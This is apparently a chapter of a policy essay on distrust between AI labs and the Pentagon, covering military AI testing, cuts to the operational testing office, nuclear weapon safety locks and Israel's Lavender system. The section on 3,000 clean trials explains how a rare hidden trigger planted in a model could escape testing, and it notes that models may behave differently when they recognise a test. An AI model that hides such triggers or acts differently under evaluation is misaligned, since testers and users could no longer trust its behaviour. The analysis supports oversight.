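The government kept talking to Anthropic throughout the lawsuit, which is the best evidence that distrust doesn't always stop communication. In April 2026 the company announced that it would offer its new model, Mythos, for defensive cybersecurity work. Before anyone outside the company could use it, Anthropic briefed senior officials at several agencies, according to the sworn statement the District Court cited. It later gave government partners access and committed substantial resources to securing critical software, at no cost to national security customers.

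On April 17 Amodei and senior White House officials had discussions about working together, described in the statement as "productive and constructive." Around then, news outlets reported that the White House budget office was setting up protocols for agencies to use Mythos. The NSA and NASA had reportedly begun deploying it. The NSA is part of the Pentagon, which had designated Anthropic weeks before.

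The most likely explanation is that officials wanted the model badly enough to deal with a company they disliked. A supplier the government needs is more likely to keep its contract after admitting a fault, so the government's need can partly make up for a lack of trust.

There are other explanations for the cooperation. Lin took it as a sign that officials had never really believed Anthropic would sabotage its models, in which case they had less distrust to overcome. The White House officials who met Amodei also weren't the people who had fallen out with him at the Pentagon, so one part of the government may have trusted Anthropic more than another did.

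Cyber defense is also easier to be candid about than war. Much of the work is finding flaws in other people's software, and Anthropic loses nothing by reporting those. Telling the Pentagon about a weakness in one of Anthropic's own models would be a harder test of candor.

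## Who tests military AI, and how does distrust affect the tests?

A lab that doesn't disclose a weakness in its model risks having testers find it. A commercial model can go through four rounds of testing before the military relies on it, and it is then monitored for as long as it stays in service.

### From the lab to the field

Suppose an army headquarters wants a language model to translate intercepted radio messages. The lab's engineers test the model first. They ask it questions with known answers, try to provoke harmful behavior and count how often it goes wrong. They have no intercepted messages, so they would mostly test translation on public text. A lab's results can matter long after the tests. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, relied on the company's own training and testing when he told the Pentagon that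 Claude wasn't safe for autonomous weapons.

Security tests come next, since the cloud provider needs to know whether an intruder could read the messages or trick the model into revealing them. *Test and Evaluation of Evolving AI Systems* (2024), from the Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office (CDAO), includes security in "systems integration" testing, which also covers whether the model works reliably with the software around it.

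The Pentagon then evaluates the model independently. Its evaluators might write messages full of slang and compare the model's translations with those of human linguists. They test each new version of Claude roughly this way. The court describes the security tests and independent evaluations as joint work by cloud providers and the Pentagon, so it isn't clear who does which part.

In operational testing, real users try the system on realistic missions against people playing the enemy. The translator's users might be tired soldiers with a poor connection, while another team broadcasts fake messages. The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), which covers operational testing of AI, tells testers to judge the people and the machine together. A good translation doesn't help if nobody has time to read it. The tests of Claude that the court describes don't go this far, because evaluators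 study the model's answers without seeing how a headquarters uses them.

Monitoring continues once the system is in service. A translation system that worked in the spring may fail by winter because the enemy has changed its slang.

| Stage | Who runs it | What it can easily miss |
|---|---|---|
| Lab's own evaluations | The lab | Military tasks and secret material |
| Security tests | Cloud provider and Pentagon | Wrong answers from a secure system |
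| Independent evaluation | Pentagon and cloud provider | How people use the answers under pressure |
| Operational testing | Military test organizations and real users | Rare failures, because realistic trials are expensive |
| Monitoring in service | Users and the Pentagon | Errors that nobody notices or reports |

### Guidance for a different kind of AI

The Pentagon wrote much of its formal testing guidance for older kinds of AI. Its operational testing manual took effect in December 2024 and focuses on supervised learning, in which a model learns from labeled examples such as pictures marked "tank" or "truck". The manual excludes generative AI, such as Claude and Gemini, until the methods for testing it mature.

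The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) is a separate guide for testers who work on a system during its development. It also leaves the problems of generative AI to later editions. Even without those problems, according to the guidebook, comprehensive testing is no longer feasible for many AI components, partly because small changes in the input can change the output a lot. Improving a model's average performance can even make its worst behavior worse. The Pentagon published the guidebook in February 2025 and the next month began using Claude Gov, a generative model that neither document properly covered.

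The AI office has filled some of this gap. In December 2024 it released a toolkit to help Pentagon staff apply an earlier memo on the risks of generative AI (CDAO, *GenAI Toolkit Operationalizes Guidelines & Guardrails Memo*, 2024). It had already hired Scale AI, a San Francisco company, on a one-year contract to build a framework for testing language models. Scale AI told DefenseScoop (2024) that it would provide sets of test questions for military tasks, such as organizing the findings of after-action reports.

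The office has also tried red-teaming with large groups of people. In 2024 it offered rewards to people who found unknown risks in language models, beginning with open-source chatbots, according to Healthcare IT News' *DoD to develop scalable genAI testing datasets*. A larger exercise, run with the nonprofit Humane Intelligence, tested three well-known language models on two medical jobs: summarizing clinical notes and giving medical advice. According to DefenseScoop's *Via genAI pilot, CDAO exposes 'biases that could impact the military's healthcare'* (2025), more than 200 people, including volunteer clinicians and healthcare analysts, wrote the sort of request they might make at work, using fictional patients, and reported what went wrong.

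The participants reported more than 800 possible vulnerabilities and biases, or about four per person. Officials said that some involved demographic bias but shared few other details. Nobody can calculate a failure rate without knowing how many conversations the participants had, and some of the findings may be trivial or duplicates. The exercise is still a good model for military testing, because a doctor knows which mistakes in a patient summary are dangerous. Officials planned to turn the results into benchmarks for judging future suppliers and to write a playbook for similar exercises elsewhere in the Pentagon. The Pentagon doesn't seem to have published comparable numbers for intelligence or targeting.

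In the first 24 hours of the campaign against Iran, US Central Command used Claude, through Palantir's Maven Smart System, to generate and prioritize roughly 1,000 targets (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026). In *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, Kane and Chaudhry ask whether the Pentagon can evaluate what it deploys. They support removing many of the old barriers to AI, but point out that the Pentagon went from one approved supplier on its most classified networks to eight without a matching increase in evaluation staff, infrastructure or legal capacity. President Trump's June memorandum, NSPM-11, made assurance one of its pillars but assigned no office or money to it.

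Kane and Chaudhry also think the 30-day deadline for deploying new models could defeat its own purpose. If nobody has worked out how a model fails, soldiers learn not to trust it and stop using it. In this case soldiers distrust the machine rather than the people who built it, and better testing is a fairly direct way to fix that.

### What a good tester needs

Testers need more access to a model than the ability to send it prompts. The guidebook says that whether test results carry over to new conditions depends on whether the model made its decisions for the right reasons. A model that identifies tanks by the mud around them will work until a tank appears on a clean road. To catch this, testers need diagnostic tools that record how the model reached its answers. The lab is best placed to supply these tools, and the Pentagon has to ask for them in the contract.

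The contract also determines how much testers can learn about the training data. A lab may have trained its model partly on artificial examples that it considers valuable property and doesn't want to share. If the lab withholds them, testing takes longer, according to the guidebook. A lab could do this even if it fully trusted the Pentagon, so distrust isn't the only reason testers have limited information.

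The military holds most of the logs of how people use a model on classified networks. It also knows what a realistic mission looks like, which is easy to get wrong. Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues (2025), in *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications*, give the example of a weapon whose AI was trained on data from many climates but tested only in temperate parts of Europe. It may do badly in the tropics. If engineers keep adjusting it until it passes the European tests, it can even get worse in places its training data covered. Simmons-Edler and colleagues add that AI researchers have been largely cut off from military discussions about such problems.

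A tester who knows about past failures can start with the most likely weak points, but the lab and the military each know about only some of those failures. When a lab hands over a model, it normally supplies a model card, which describes the model's purpose and lists its known problems. The card's usefulness depends on the lab's willingness to fill it in honestly.

Two senators want to rely less on that willingness. *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight* (Vincent, 2026) describes a bill from Jim Banks, a Republican, and Kirsten Gillibrand, a Democrat, that would apply to AI suppliers with Pentagon deals worth $100 million or more. These companies would have to tell the Pentagon about security incidents, models that evaded safeguards, and "concerning" things a model did without being asked. They would have 72 hours to report an incident such as the theft of a model,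 and seven days to report a serious vulnerability after recognizing it as serious. Every 90 days, they would certify that their information was still accurate and complete.

The bill would give testers a much better list of things to check. It might also discourage labs from hiding faults, since doing so would break a rule and perhaps involve signing a false certificate. But the seven days start only when the company decides that a problem matters, so a lab that would rather not know could investigate slowly.

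### Hegseth cuts the testing office

Congress created the office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) in 1983. The armed services run their own operational tests. DOT&E checks whether those tests are good enough and reports the results to Congress. It also wrote the operational testing manual for AI.

On May 27, 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the office to shrink to 30 civilian and 15 military posts, with no more than one senior executive. In the Department of Defense's *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025), he wrote that an internal review had found "redundant, non-essential, non-statutory functions" that slowed the delivery of weapons. He also ordered the office's contractor support to end within seven days and predicted savings of more than $300 million a year.

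Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026) reports that the office had 126 authorized civilian posts at the time and had filled 106 of them, though The Washington Times (2025) counted only 82 civilians and 12 people in uniform. By January 2026 the office had recovered to 45 authorized civilian posts, according to GAO. The recovery was uneven. The cyber program had started with ten posts, fallen to five and returned to nine, while the land warfare group had five left out of 19.

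The office also lost its directorate for emerging technologies, according to Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026). The head of that directorate had been a sponsor of research on how to test AI and other systems that keep changing, published as the Acquisition Innovation Research Center's *Digital Transformation in Test and Evaluation* (2023). The people most likely to update the manual for language models lost their directorate, though other staff may have taken over this work.

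GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) is the best evidence of what happened after the job cuts. The remaining staff had more work than they could handle, and some had to oversee types of weapon outside their expertise. Stopping one support contract disrupted access to test data for about two months. Staff told GAO that troops were now more likely to receive weapons with "undocumented operational shortfalls". They weren't neutral, since they had just watched most of their colleagues lose their jobs, but they were best placed to know.

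The number of programs on the office's oversight list fell from 265 in fiscal 2024 to 173 in fiscal 2025, after staying fairly steady for years. Part of the drop occurred because some programs had finished testing and the Pentagon had canceled or merged others. GAO did not identify any weapon that reached troops with a fault the office would otherwise have caught. But such a fault might take years to be discovered, and a smaller testing office is less likely to find it.

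The cut probably matters more for AI inside a missile or a command system than for an office chatbot, because DOT&E mainly oversees weapon programs. The office can also miss new software that is bought through a faster process. In February 2026, its oversight list included only 15 of about 110 efforts in one such process, the middle tier of acquisition.

Hegseth defended his wider changes in November 2025 by saying, "We mean to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk." He has a point, because soldiers who wait years for a well-tested weapon have to fight with an older one. But the trade works only if someone can estimate both risks, and DOT&E's job is to estimate one of them. Congress asked the office to report on how the reorganization had affected its testing, and by May 2026 the report was overdue.

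Carroll Quade, whom Hegseth put in charge of DOT&E on the day of the cut, gave a more positive account in its *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026), writing that the office had maintained its objectivity and independence.

Hegseth's memo does not concern AI companies or their employees, and he signed it months before the dispute with Anthropic began. The Pentagon's chief spokesman, Sean Parnell, even said that the cut "empowers the Services and Combatant Commands with greater trust", DefenseScoop reported. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Cut to DOD's Test Enterprise Alarms Critics, Fearing Loss of 'Honest Broker'*, former senior defense officials said the cut might speed up weapons deliveries but could also remove critical independent oversight. The largest documented loss of testing capacity in this period therefore came from Pentagon leaders who had lost patience with their own inspectors, and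 had little to do with distrust of technologists.

### How close should testers be to the supplier?

DOT&E now wants to "greatly reduce, if not eliminate" the barriers between contractor tests, development tests and final operational tests. Testers would see a system earlier, when its faults are cheaper to fix, and wouldn't repeat work that others had done well. GAO has also urged the Pentagon to involve testers earlier and keep asking users for their views. The Pentagon fully agreed with seven of GAO's 13 recommendations, partly agreed with five and rejected one.

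Testers risk depending on the supplier's numbers and its ideas about what is worth testing. To guard against this, the operational testing manual sensibly calls for two sets of test data. Developers and testers share the first, so that both measure the model in the same way. Testers keep the second, independent set to themselves, and it includes unfamiliar situations and some deliberately faulty inputs. Developers never see it, so they can't train the model to pass it. This distrust is useful because testers apply it to every supplier and nobody has to accuse anyone of cheating.

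To prevent bias, officials also hid which company had built each model in the medical red-teaming exercise. An evaluator who thought that Anthropic was disloyal, or that xAI was careless, couldn't mark down that company's model for that reason. Officials refused to name the models even afterward, so other hospitals couldn't learn which one to avoid.

A test can lack independence even when no one from an AI lab takes part in it. Scale AI, which the Pentagon hired to build its testing framework, also developed Defense Llama, a model that Simmons-Edler and colleagues list as a tool for command, targeting and writing reports. There's no sign that Scale AI designed the framework to favor its own model, but a rival lab with a poor score might wonder whether it did. The Pentagon could avoid this doubt by having someone without a competing model review the tests.

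Distrust does more damage when it becomes personal. An evaluator with a month to examine a new model might spend most of it looking for sabotage by a company that officials have called hostile. That would leave less time to check for wrong translations and invented facts, which are much more likely. Kane and Chaudhry cite a 2025 benchmark on which leading models made up answers to between 27% and 85% of short factual questions. Newer models may well do better, but the wide range shows why evaluators need time to test each task separately.

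A break with a supplier can also interrupt work that helps testers. After President Trump ordered agencies to stop using Claude, the National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains US nuclear warheads, told its teams to pause any work it funded that used the model. It also sent Anthropic stop-work orders, which halt any testing along with other work.

A lab that expects the Pentagon to use its test results against it may bargain for a contract that lets it reveal as little as possible. The Pentagon's testers could still send the model prompts and grade the answers, but they would have to find every weakness themselves, including the ones the lab already knew about.

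The same distrust can lead to better or worse tests. Officials who doubt a lab's scores and pay for their own tests have made the system safer. If they cut off contact with the lab instead, their testers know less than before.

### What 3,000 clean trials can prove

Suppose evaluators give a model 3,000 tasks and it completes every one correctly. If its true failure rate were 1 in 1,000, the chance of such a clean run would be:

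**0.999³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05, or about 5%**

The evaluators can therefore say with 95% confidence, whatever anyone thinks of the lab, that the failure rate is below about 1 in 1,000. If there had been a single failure in the 3,000 trials, they could only say it was below about 1 in 630.

The calculation assumes that the trials are independent and resemble the work the model will do. A translation model's success on 3,000 messages in one dialect is little evidence that it can handle another. Recent models also often recognize when they are being tested, and a model that does may behave differently when deployed.

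A hidden behavior can be much rarer than an ordinary mistake. Suppose something in 1 input out of 100,000 makes the model misbehave. The chance that it shows up at least once in 3,000 trials is:

**1 − 0.99999³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.03, or about 3%**

| How often the behavior appears | Chance of seeing it in 3,000 trials | Trials needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 input in 1,000 | 95% | About 3,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 26% | About 30,000 |
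| 1 in 100,000 | 3% | About 300,000 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.3% | About 3 million |

If a person needs five minutes to check each answer, checking 3,000 trials takes 250 hours, which a small team can manage in a week or two. Checking 300,000 would take one person more than 12 years of full-time work. Software can grade many answers faster, but somebody then has to test the software.

A behavior this rare can still matter because the Pentagon uses these models so widely. GenAI.mil, its general AI portal, had almost 1.7 million users by July 2026 (Kelley, 2026, *GenAI.mil records almost 1.7M users, plans new model additions*). If each of them sent one prompt a day to the same model, a behavior triggered by 1 input in 100,000 would appear about 17 times a day. Users might well notice it soon, which is a good reason to monitor models in service. In a system that only a few people use, and only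 in wartime, the behavior might first appear when a failure would do the most harm.

A saboteur would be harder to catch than the table suggests. To hide a behavior, the saboteur would choose a trigger that almost never occurs by accident, such as a particular string of words, and use it only when needed. Millions of ordinary prompts might never set it off. Testers would do better to look inside the model, examine its training data and ask who had been able to change it, but most of this requires cooperation from the lab, the supplier they may distrust.

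There is no good evidence that Anthropic or any other lab has hidden such a trigger in a military model. The 3% applies equally to Claude and to OpenAI's and Google's models. An official who demanded proof that a model contained nothing hidden would have to reject all of them.

Anthropic and the Pentagon could have settled more of their argument through testing than either seems to have tried to. To check whether Claude was reliable enough for autonomous weapons, they could have agreed on a set of simulated engagements and an acceptable error rate, run the trials, and published as much as secrecy allowed. Good results would have weakened Anthropic's technical objection, while bad results would have made it much harder to dismiss as ideology. Testing could not have settled the argument over surveillance, because Anthropic's main objection there was to what the law permits.

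Tests can also catch a supplier in a lie, but they can't prove that it is honest. If a lab says its model will answer questions about chemical weapons defense and the model refuses, officials have some reason to trust the lab less, although it may just have made a mistake. Officials can also repeat a random sample of the lab's own tests. Matching scores would be some evidence that the lab reports its results truthfully, but would do little to rule out a trigger that it had deliberately hidden in the model.

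## Would more trust make military AI safer?

Tests can't prove that a supplier is honest, but more trust between technologists and the military wouldn't necessarily make defense AI safer. Something other than distrust may have weakened safety practices, and even if distrust was the cause, more trust might not repair them. People who trust each other completely can still put a dangerous system into service.

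Trust can also go too far, because an official who defers to a general or an AI lab stops checking their judgment. *Principals with Agency* (2022) describes how American politicians defer to the military, partly because polls over two decades have shown the public growing more inclined to trust it over civilian leaders on the use of force.

### What else could explain weak safety practice?

Secrecy can keep a company from seeing how the military uses its AI even when the military trusts the company. Pentagon officials trusted Google enough to put its models on classified networks, but Google can't see what users do there any more than Anthropic could.

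Haste affects favored suppliers too, because Hegseth's 30-day target for deploying new models applies to all of them. Simmons-Edler and colleagues suggest further causes. Policymakers may resist regulating military AI unilaterally because they fear losing a strategic advantage, usually over China in Washington's case. Certification procedures were also designed for conventional weapons and give little guidance on AI, a problem that would remain even if testers and labs got along perfectly.

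| Possible main cause | What would point to it | What is known so far |
|---|---|---|
| Distrust | Testing is worse for suppliers that officials dislike | Contact with Anthropic suffered, but nobody has published a comparison of testing |
| Secrecy | Trusted suppliers lack the same information | Google can't see classified use either |
| Haste | Testing shrinks when deadlines do, whoever the supplier is | The 30-day target covers everyone, but its effect on tests isn't public |
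| Budgets and staff | Ordinary weapons lose testing too | They did, after the 2025 cut to the operational testing office |
| Competition with China | Officials relax tests most for systems meant for a war with China | No public breakdown exists |
| Party politics | Practices change when the presidency does | Some rules did, but the Responsible AI council had already lapsed under Biden |

Someone with access to GAO's files could first sort the ten AI projects it examined by who built the software. If systems that military engineers built have the same monitoring gaps as systems bought from companies, distrust between the military and the companies can't be the main reason for those gaps.

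The causes also combine. An evaluator who has a month to examine a model has to take many of the lab's claims on faith or reject the model. With six months, it would matter much less whether the evaluator trusted the lab.

Based on public information, testing probably weakened more because of haste and staff losses than because of distrust. Distrust better explains why officials stopped consulting one supplier.

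### The locks on nuclear weapons

American nuclear weapons are probably the best example of suspicion making a military technology safer. In *Guarding the Guardians*, Feaver (1992) examined how civilians have controlled them since 1945 and described an "always/never" dilemma, in which the weapons must always work when the president orders their use and never work otherwise. A lock helps prevent unauthorized use, but it could also jam when the order comes. Officers who expected to fight the war tended to worry that a bomb wouldn't go off, while civilian officials tended to worry that one would go off without permission.

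Much of the safety engineering took place at Sandia, a New Mexico laboratory that worked for the Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency responsible for building the bombs. Stevens (2001), who was one of the laboratory's safety managers, recounts this work in *The Origins and Evolution of S2C at Sandia National Laboratories* ("S2C" stands for safety, security and use control). He therefore gives Sandia's side of some bitter arguments.

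In December 1960, members of Congress visited American nuclear forces in Europe and began to worry about who really had custody of the weapons. A Los Alamos scientist traveling with them remembered a switch that Sandia had invented. It sat inside the weapon's case and closed only when it received the right series of electrical pulses from outside, so a soldier without the code couldn't arm the bomb. Some of the high-level studies that followed recommended no such device, on the grounds that guarding the weapons was enough. The armed services insisted on changing the device's name from "Prescribed Action Link" to "Permissive Action Link". In June 1962, President Kennedy ordered the devices for all US nuclear weapons deployed in support of NATO.

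The early locks had battery problems, so two Sandia engineers went to Europe to work with the soldiers on fixing them. Stevens thinks their presence eased some of the resentment. Civilians had pushed for the locks partly out of suspicion, but engineers and soldiers had to cooperate to make them work.

From 1960, groups made up mostly of military members reviewed the safety of each nuclear weapon system. Each group had only one civilian voting member, who came from the Atomic Energy Commission. Any member who disagreed could attach a minority opinion, and over the next 15 years the civilian members submitted more than 90% of these opinions.

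One of them concerned the Navy's Polaris missile. Around 1970, a review raised the possibility that a knowledgeable crew member could launch the missile by tampering with metal shields around its launch circuits. The Navy proposed fixes that satisfied the military members who had shared the concern, but Richard Shay, the civilian, continued to object alone. With technical help from Sandia, he showed how easily somebody could get through a shield, and the Navy eventually had to make changes that cost millions of dollars.

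A similar argument over the Army's Safeguard missile-defense system ended in a joint investigation. In 1972 the Army's own safety committee, advised by a Sandia engineer, found that the design didn't do enough to prevent a nuclear explosion in an accident. The Army's project office appealed to Carl Walske, the Pentagon official responsible for atomic energy, who in 1968 had set a limit of one in a million on the chance of an accident detonating a warhead. Walske found the Army's calculations unconvincing and ordered a special assessment.

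Jack Hickman, a Sandia analyst, discovered that a single electrical fault could burn through an open safety switch and trigger the launch circuits of the Sprint interceptor. Army and civilian engineers had about a year and a half before deployment. They corrected the circuits but couldn't fix everything in time, so a new rule kept the warhead disconnected until crews were about to lower the missile into its silo.

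The two sides in these disputes weren't always civilian and military. In early 1974 Sandia engineers proposed refitting older bombs with better safety devices, and two of the laboratory's own vice presidents objected, partly because a refit would imply that Sandia had made mistakes. That November another vice president, Glenn Fowler, wrote to the Atomic Energy Commission anyway, recommending that the government retire or refit seven types of air-delivered weapon. Officials mostly stalled. When Sandia showed them weapon parts that had burned or been crushed in tests and accidents, Donald Cotter, the Pentagon's senior nuclear official, was reportedly furious. Cotter had helped to develop and promote the coded locks as an engineer at Sandia, but his priorities seem to have changed when he changed employers.

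A safety device may go unused even after everyone has agreed to install it. In the late 1970s, the Air Force wanted to carry a new bomb on the F-4, an older jet that couldn't send one of the required arming signals in flight. The Air Force chose to bypass one of the bomb's two safety features when crews loaded the bomb, although Sandia would have preferred to do so just before takeoff. As a result, the aircraft stood on alert with only the other safety feature working.

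Outside pressure sometimes mattered more than engineers' warnings. The National Security Archive (2022), which obtained Stevens's history under the Freedom of Information Act, describes how senior officials dodged questions about a nuclear missile that B-52 bombers carried on alert. In 1990, Defense Secretary Dick Cheney banned crews from loading it in peacetime, after a senator took an interest and the *Washington Post* exposed the problem.

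Elliott gives more weight to events than to institutional rivalry. In this reading, several safety features came from severe accidents in the 1960s, and most control systems came from political worries, such as those about placing weapons in potentially unstable countries. The coded lock fits this account fairly well. So does the 1961 crash in North Carolina, when a B-52 broke up and dropped two hydrogen bombs. One went through much of its arming sequence, and a single switch in the "safe" position prevented it from exploding. But The American Scholar's *On the Brink* recounts that Sandia's engineers still had to persuade the Pentagon to make weapons safer, often against Air Force officers and civilians who feared the changes would reduce readiness.

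The political scientist Scott Sagan, who wrote that article, doesn't think the story ends well. For *The Limits of Safety* (1993), he studied nuclear close calls using formerly classified archives. He found that backup systems, discipline and learning from mistakes had not made the arsenal safe, and that political maneuvering and cover-ups had limited the learning. He later added that each extra precaution makes a system more complex and can make its operators overconfident. In 2007 an Air Force crew unknowingly flew six nuclear-armed cruise missiles from North Dakota to Louisiana because everyone assumed somebody else had checked them. Two organizations that distrust each other can also make this mistake if each relies on the other's inspection.

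The comparison with AI is weakest on who checked safety. The Atomic Energy Commission was part of the government and voted in the safety reviews, whereas an AI lab is a seller with no vote. The coded locks also enforced the president's decisions, while Anthropic's two bans would have restricted them. Because of these differences, an official can admire Sandia and object to Anthropic without being inconsistent.

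Making nuclear weapons safe was also a neater engineering problem than making AI safe. Everybody agreed that a bomb must not explode in a fire, and engineers could test its components by burning them. People disagree about what a language model should refuse to do, and its maker may replace it within months. AI should be easier to make safe in one respect, because soldiers use it every day and can find its faults, whereas nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945.

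The most useful lesson for AI is probably that people who are suspicious of a system need access to it. Shay had a vote, experts who could cut into a shield, and a senior official willing to overrule the Navy. Without those, he could not have tested his suspicions about Polaris or acted on them.

### When soldiers and engineers are close

Technologists and the military are much closer in Israel than in the United States. Conscription puts many future engineers in uniform, and veterans of Unit 8200, a military intelligence unit, have founded many of the country's technology companies. In 2021 an officer published a book under the pen name "Brigadier General Y.S." that proposed a machine to process huge amounts of data and generate thousands of potential targets. *Lavender* (Abraham, 2024), an investigation for the Israeli-Palestinian magazine +972 and its sister site Local Call, identified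 him as the commander of Unit 8200.

Abraham reported that after the Hamas attack of October 7, 2023, the Israeli army used an AI system called Lavender to mark suspected militants for assassination. His intelligence sources said the system had learned to recognize militants from data such as photos, phone records and social media connections (Fortune, 2024). The Lieber Institute, a center for the law of war at West Point, cites his figure of at least 37,000 recommendations in the first six weeks.

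The army tested Lavender, by Abraham's account. Intelligence staff checked a random sample of several hundred names by hand and found the system was right about 90% of the time. The army then gave officers sweeping approval to adopt Lavender's lists without examining the raw intelligence. In the extract in Longreads' *Lavender* (2024), one source said he spent about "20 seconds" on each target, just to make sure it was male. If the error rate of about 10% held across 37,000 names, the system marked about 3,700 people by mistake.

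The army denies much of this. In a statement reproduced in The Guardian's *Israel Defence Forces’ response to claims about use of ‘Lavender’ AI database* (2024), it said it does not use an AI system to identify terrorists and that its analysts must examine targets independently. It called Lavender "simply a database", according to Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024), and rejected "outright" the claim that it had a policy of killing tens of thousands of people. ThePrint noted that the army didn't dispute that the tool exists. Days later an army spokesman defended using Lavender to collect and analyze information about suspected Hamas targets, UPI (2024) reported.

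The Washington Times (2024) pointed out that Abraham was not a dispassionate observer, since he had written that Israel bombed a close friend's home. His sources are anonymous and outsiders can't examine Lavender, so the central dispute remains unsettled. Human Rights Watch (2024) found that four digital tools the army used in Gaza relied on faulty data and rough approximations.

If Abraham's sources are right, military intelligence both built and used the system, so distrust between builders and users wasn't the problem. The army measured the error rate, accepted it, and then let officers skip most of the checks that might have caught the errors. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* suggests that officers who reviewed targets too quickly were probably tired, under pressure to approve many targets, and relying too much on the machine.

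Closeness between the army and its developers may have made it easier to deploy Lavender, since no outside supplier had to agree. But the weeks after October 7 are a poor test of closeness in general, because an army in the same situation that was on bad terms with its software supplier might have accepted the same error rate.

China's government has a national policy, called military-civil fusion, of getting companies, universities and the armed forces to share technology and expertise. Simmons-Edler and colleagues list three Chinese systems in their survey of military AI: a command chatbot called ChatBIT, an aircraft that carries drone swarms and a robotic patrol ship. Public sources up to 2024 showed all three only in demonstrations, though China may well have secret systems in service.

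Chinese officers and defense researchers have published their own doubts about military AI. Sam Bresnick of CSET reviewed dozens of Chinese-language journal articles for *China's Military AI Roadblocks* (2024). The writers complained about military data and testing, and some doubted that AI systems were trustworthy enough for war. A few may have wanted bigger budgets. Even so, their complaints suggest that military-civil fusion hasn't solved the reliability problem.

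China and the United States don't publish comparable test results, so none of this shows that China tests its systems less well. Fusion also differs from trust, because a company that can't easily refuse the army may cooperate with it while trusting it very little.

Neither country provides good evidence that closeness leads to better testing. Abraham's account of Israel's experience suggests that people who work closely together can agree too easily on what counts as good enough.

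### Do AI companies lower the standard?

Khlaaf and Myers West (2025) argue in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* that bringing AI companies into defense can itself make systems less safe. Both work at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry. They start from the ideas of Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer who helped found modern risk analysis. Starr thought that in a democracy, technical experts should calculate a risk and society should decide how much of it to accept. For nuclear power he recommended a limit of about 100 deaths a year per million people, roughly the risk people already accept in daily life.

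No legislature or other public body has set such a limit for AI. Khlaaf and Myers West argue that AI labs and "AI safety" organizations have set their own, using fear of China and of speculative "existential" risks to justify rapid adoption. The labs have also changed the meaning of terms borrowed from safety engineering. A "safety case" used to be a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for one application in one environment. Labs now use the term for claims about a general model, such as the claim that it will not cause a "large-scale catastrophe".

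The meaning of "red-teaming" has changed in a similar way. In cybersecurity it meant staging a realistic attack to see whether an organization could detect and respond to it, but in AI it often means prompting a model until it produces something harmful. An official who knows the older meaning may think that a supplier that has red-teamed its model has met the cybersecurity standard.

Khlaaf and Myers West compare this with aviation, where regulators certify each aircraft design against requirements specific to it, not vehicles in general. A model's scores on general puzzles are likewise weak evidence of whether it can identify a missile launcher. They criticize the Pentagon's Task Force Lima, set up to evaluate generative AI, for choosing broad "capabilities" evaluations over traditional safety methods.

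Traditional safety engineering can be exact. One common scale, the safety integrity level, limits how often a protective system may fail when someone needs it. The last column below shows how many trials without a failure would demonstrate each limit with 95% confidence.

| Safety integrity level | Failure rate must be below | Clean trials needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (lowest) | 10% | About 30 |
| 2 | 1% | About 300 |
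| 3 | 0.1% | About 3,000 |
| 4 (highest) | 0.01% | About 30,000 |

The error rate that Abraham reported for Lavender would just miss the lowest level. The comparison is loose, because engineers designed the scale for systems such as emergency shutoffs, not for deciding who belongs to Hamas, but it gives an idea of how much the two fields' standards differ. Khlaaf and Myers West also cite reporting on an Israeli algorithm that estimated the number of civilians near a target from mobile phone data. The estimate left out people whose phones were switched off and children who didn't have one.

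Their complaint about vocabulary is convincing, but their claim about who lowered the standard is less so, at least for the United States. Hegseth, not an AI lab, called testing a "blocker" and cut the operational testing office. The labs also weren't responsible for the omission of generative AI from the Pentagon's testing manual. Simmons-Edler and colleagues' point about certification suggests that in many cases no suitable standard existed in the first place.

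Anthropic is hard to reconcile with the argument that AI labs put rapid adoption first, because it lost the Pentagon's business by insisting that its model was too unreliable for autonomous weapons. Khlaaf and Myers West could answer that a private company was still deciding what level of risk was acceptable, which Starr thought experts shouldn't do. That answer would put them close to the Pentagon's position, although they want public deliberation and the Pentagon settled the matter with a six-page memo.

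They also give the US too much credit in saying that it set its Cold War safety thresholds largely through broad democratic deliberation. According to Stevens, one Pentagon official set the one-in-a-million limit by letter, the Army tried to reinterpret it, and the public knew little about any of this.

Khlaaf and Myers West reject average human performance as a standard for AI, because AI fails in different and less predictable ways than people do. That is a good reason not to rely on this standard alone, but a commander choosing between a model and an exhausted analyst still needs to know which makes more mistakes.

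A proper test of the argument would compare the error rates the military accepted for the same job before and after AI labs became involved, but such figures don't seem to be public. For now, the paper gives officials a good reason to ask what a lab means by "safety case", but it doesn't show that they would be safer without the lab.

### Checking and exclusion

Distrust helped make nuclear weapons safer when it led someone to examine a circuit, but it could also lead people to shut out the examiners. By Stevens's account, an Army official in the 1970s opposed any role for Sandia and the civilian energy agency in decisions about nuclear weapons held by the military, and obstructed agreements that would have given them a formal say. Excluding them would have reduced criticism of the Army without changing the circuits in the weapons.

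One way to tell checking from exclusion is whether the other side can change the result. The Army could satisfy its critics over Safeguard by fixing the launch circuits, and could then deploy the missiles. Anthropic had no comparable chance to answer the fear of sabotage before the Pentagon designated it.

Officials are sometimes right to exclude a supplier, such as one that refuses inspection or that testers catch secretly altering its product. A buyer may also reasonably drop a supplier whose terms it can't accept, which needn't involve distrust. But if officials suspect a hidden fault, they should normally check for it before excluding the supplier. Once a supplier is excluded, its engineers stop answering questions, and the replacement has undiscovered faults of its own.

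Technologists' distrust of the military can also make AI safer when it leads them to check the systems they are asked to work on. For example, an engineer might refuse to work on a targeting system until she has seen its test results. If she refuses all military work, she may be following her conscience, and has every right to, but she won't find the faults in the systems that other people build.

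## What can make cooperation work when trust is low?

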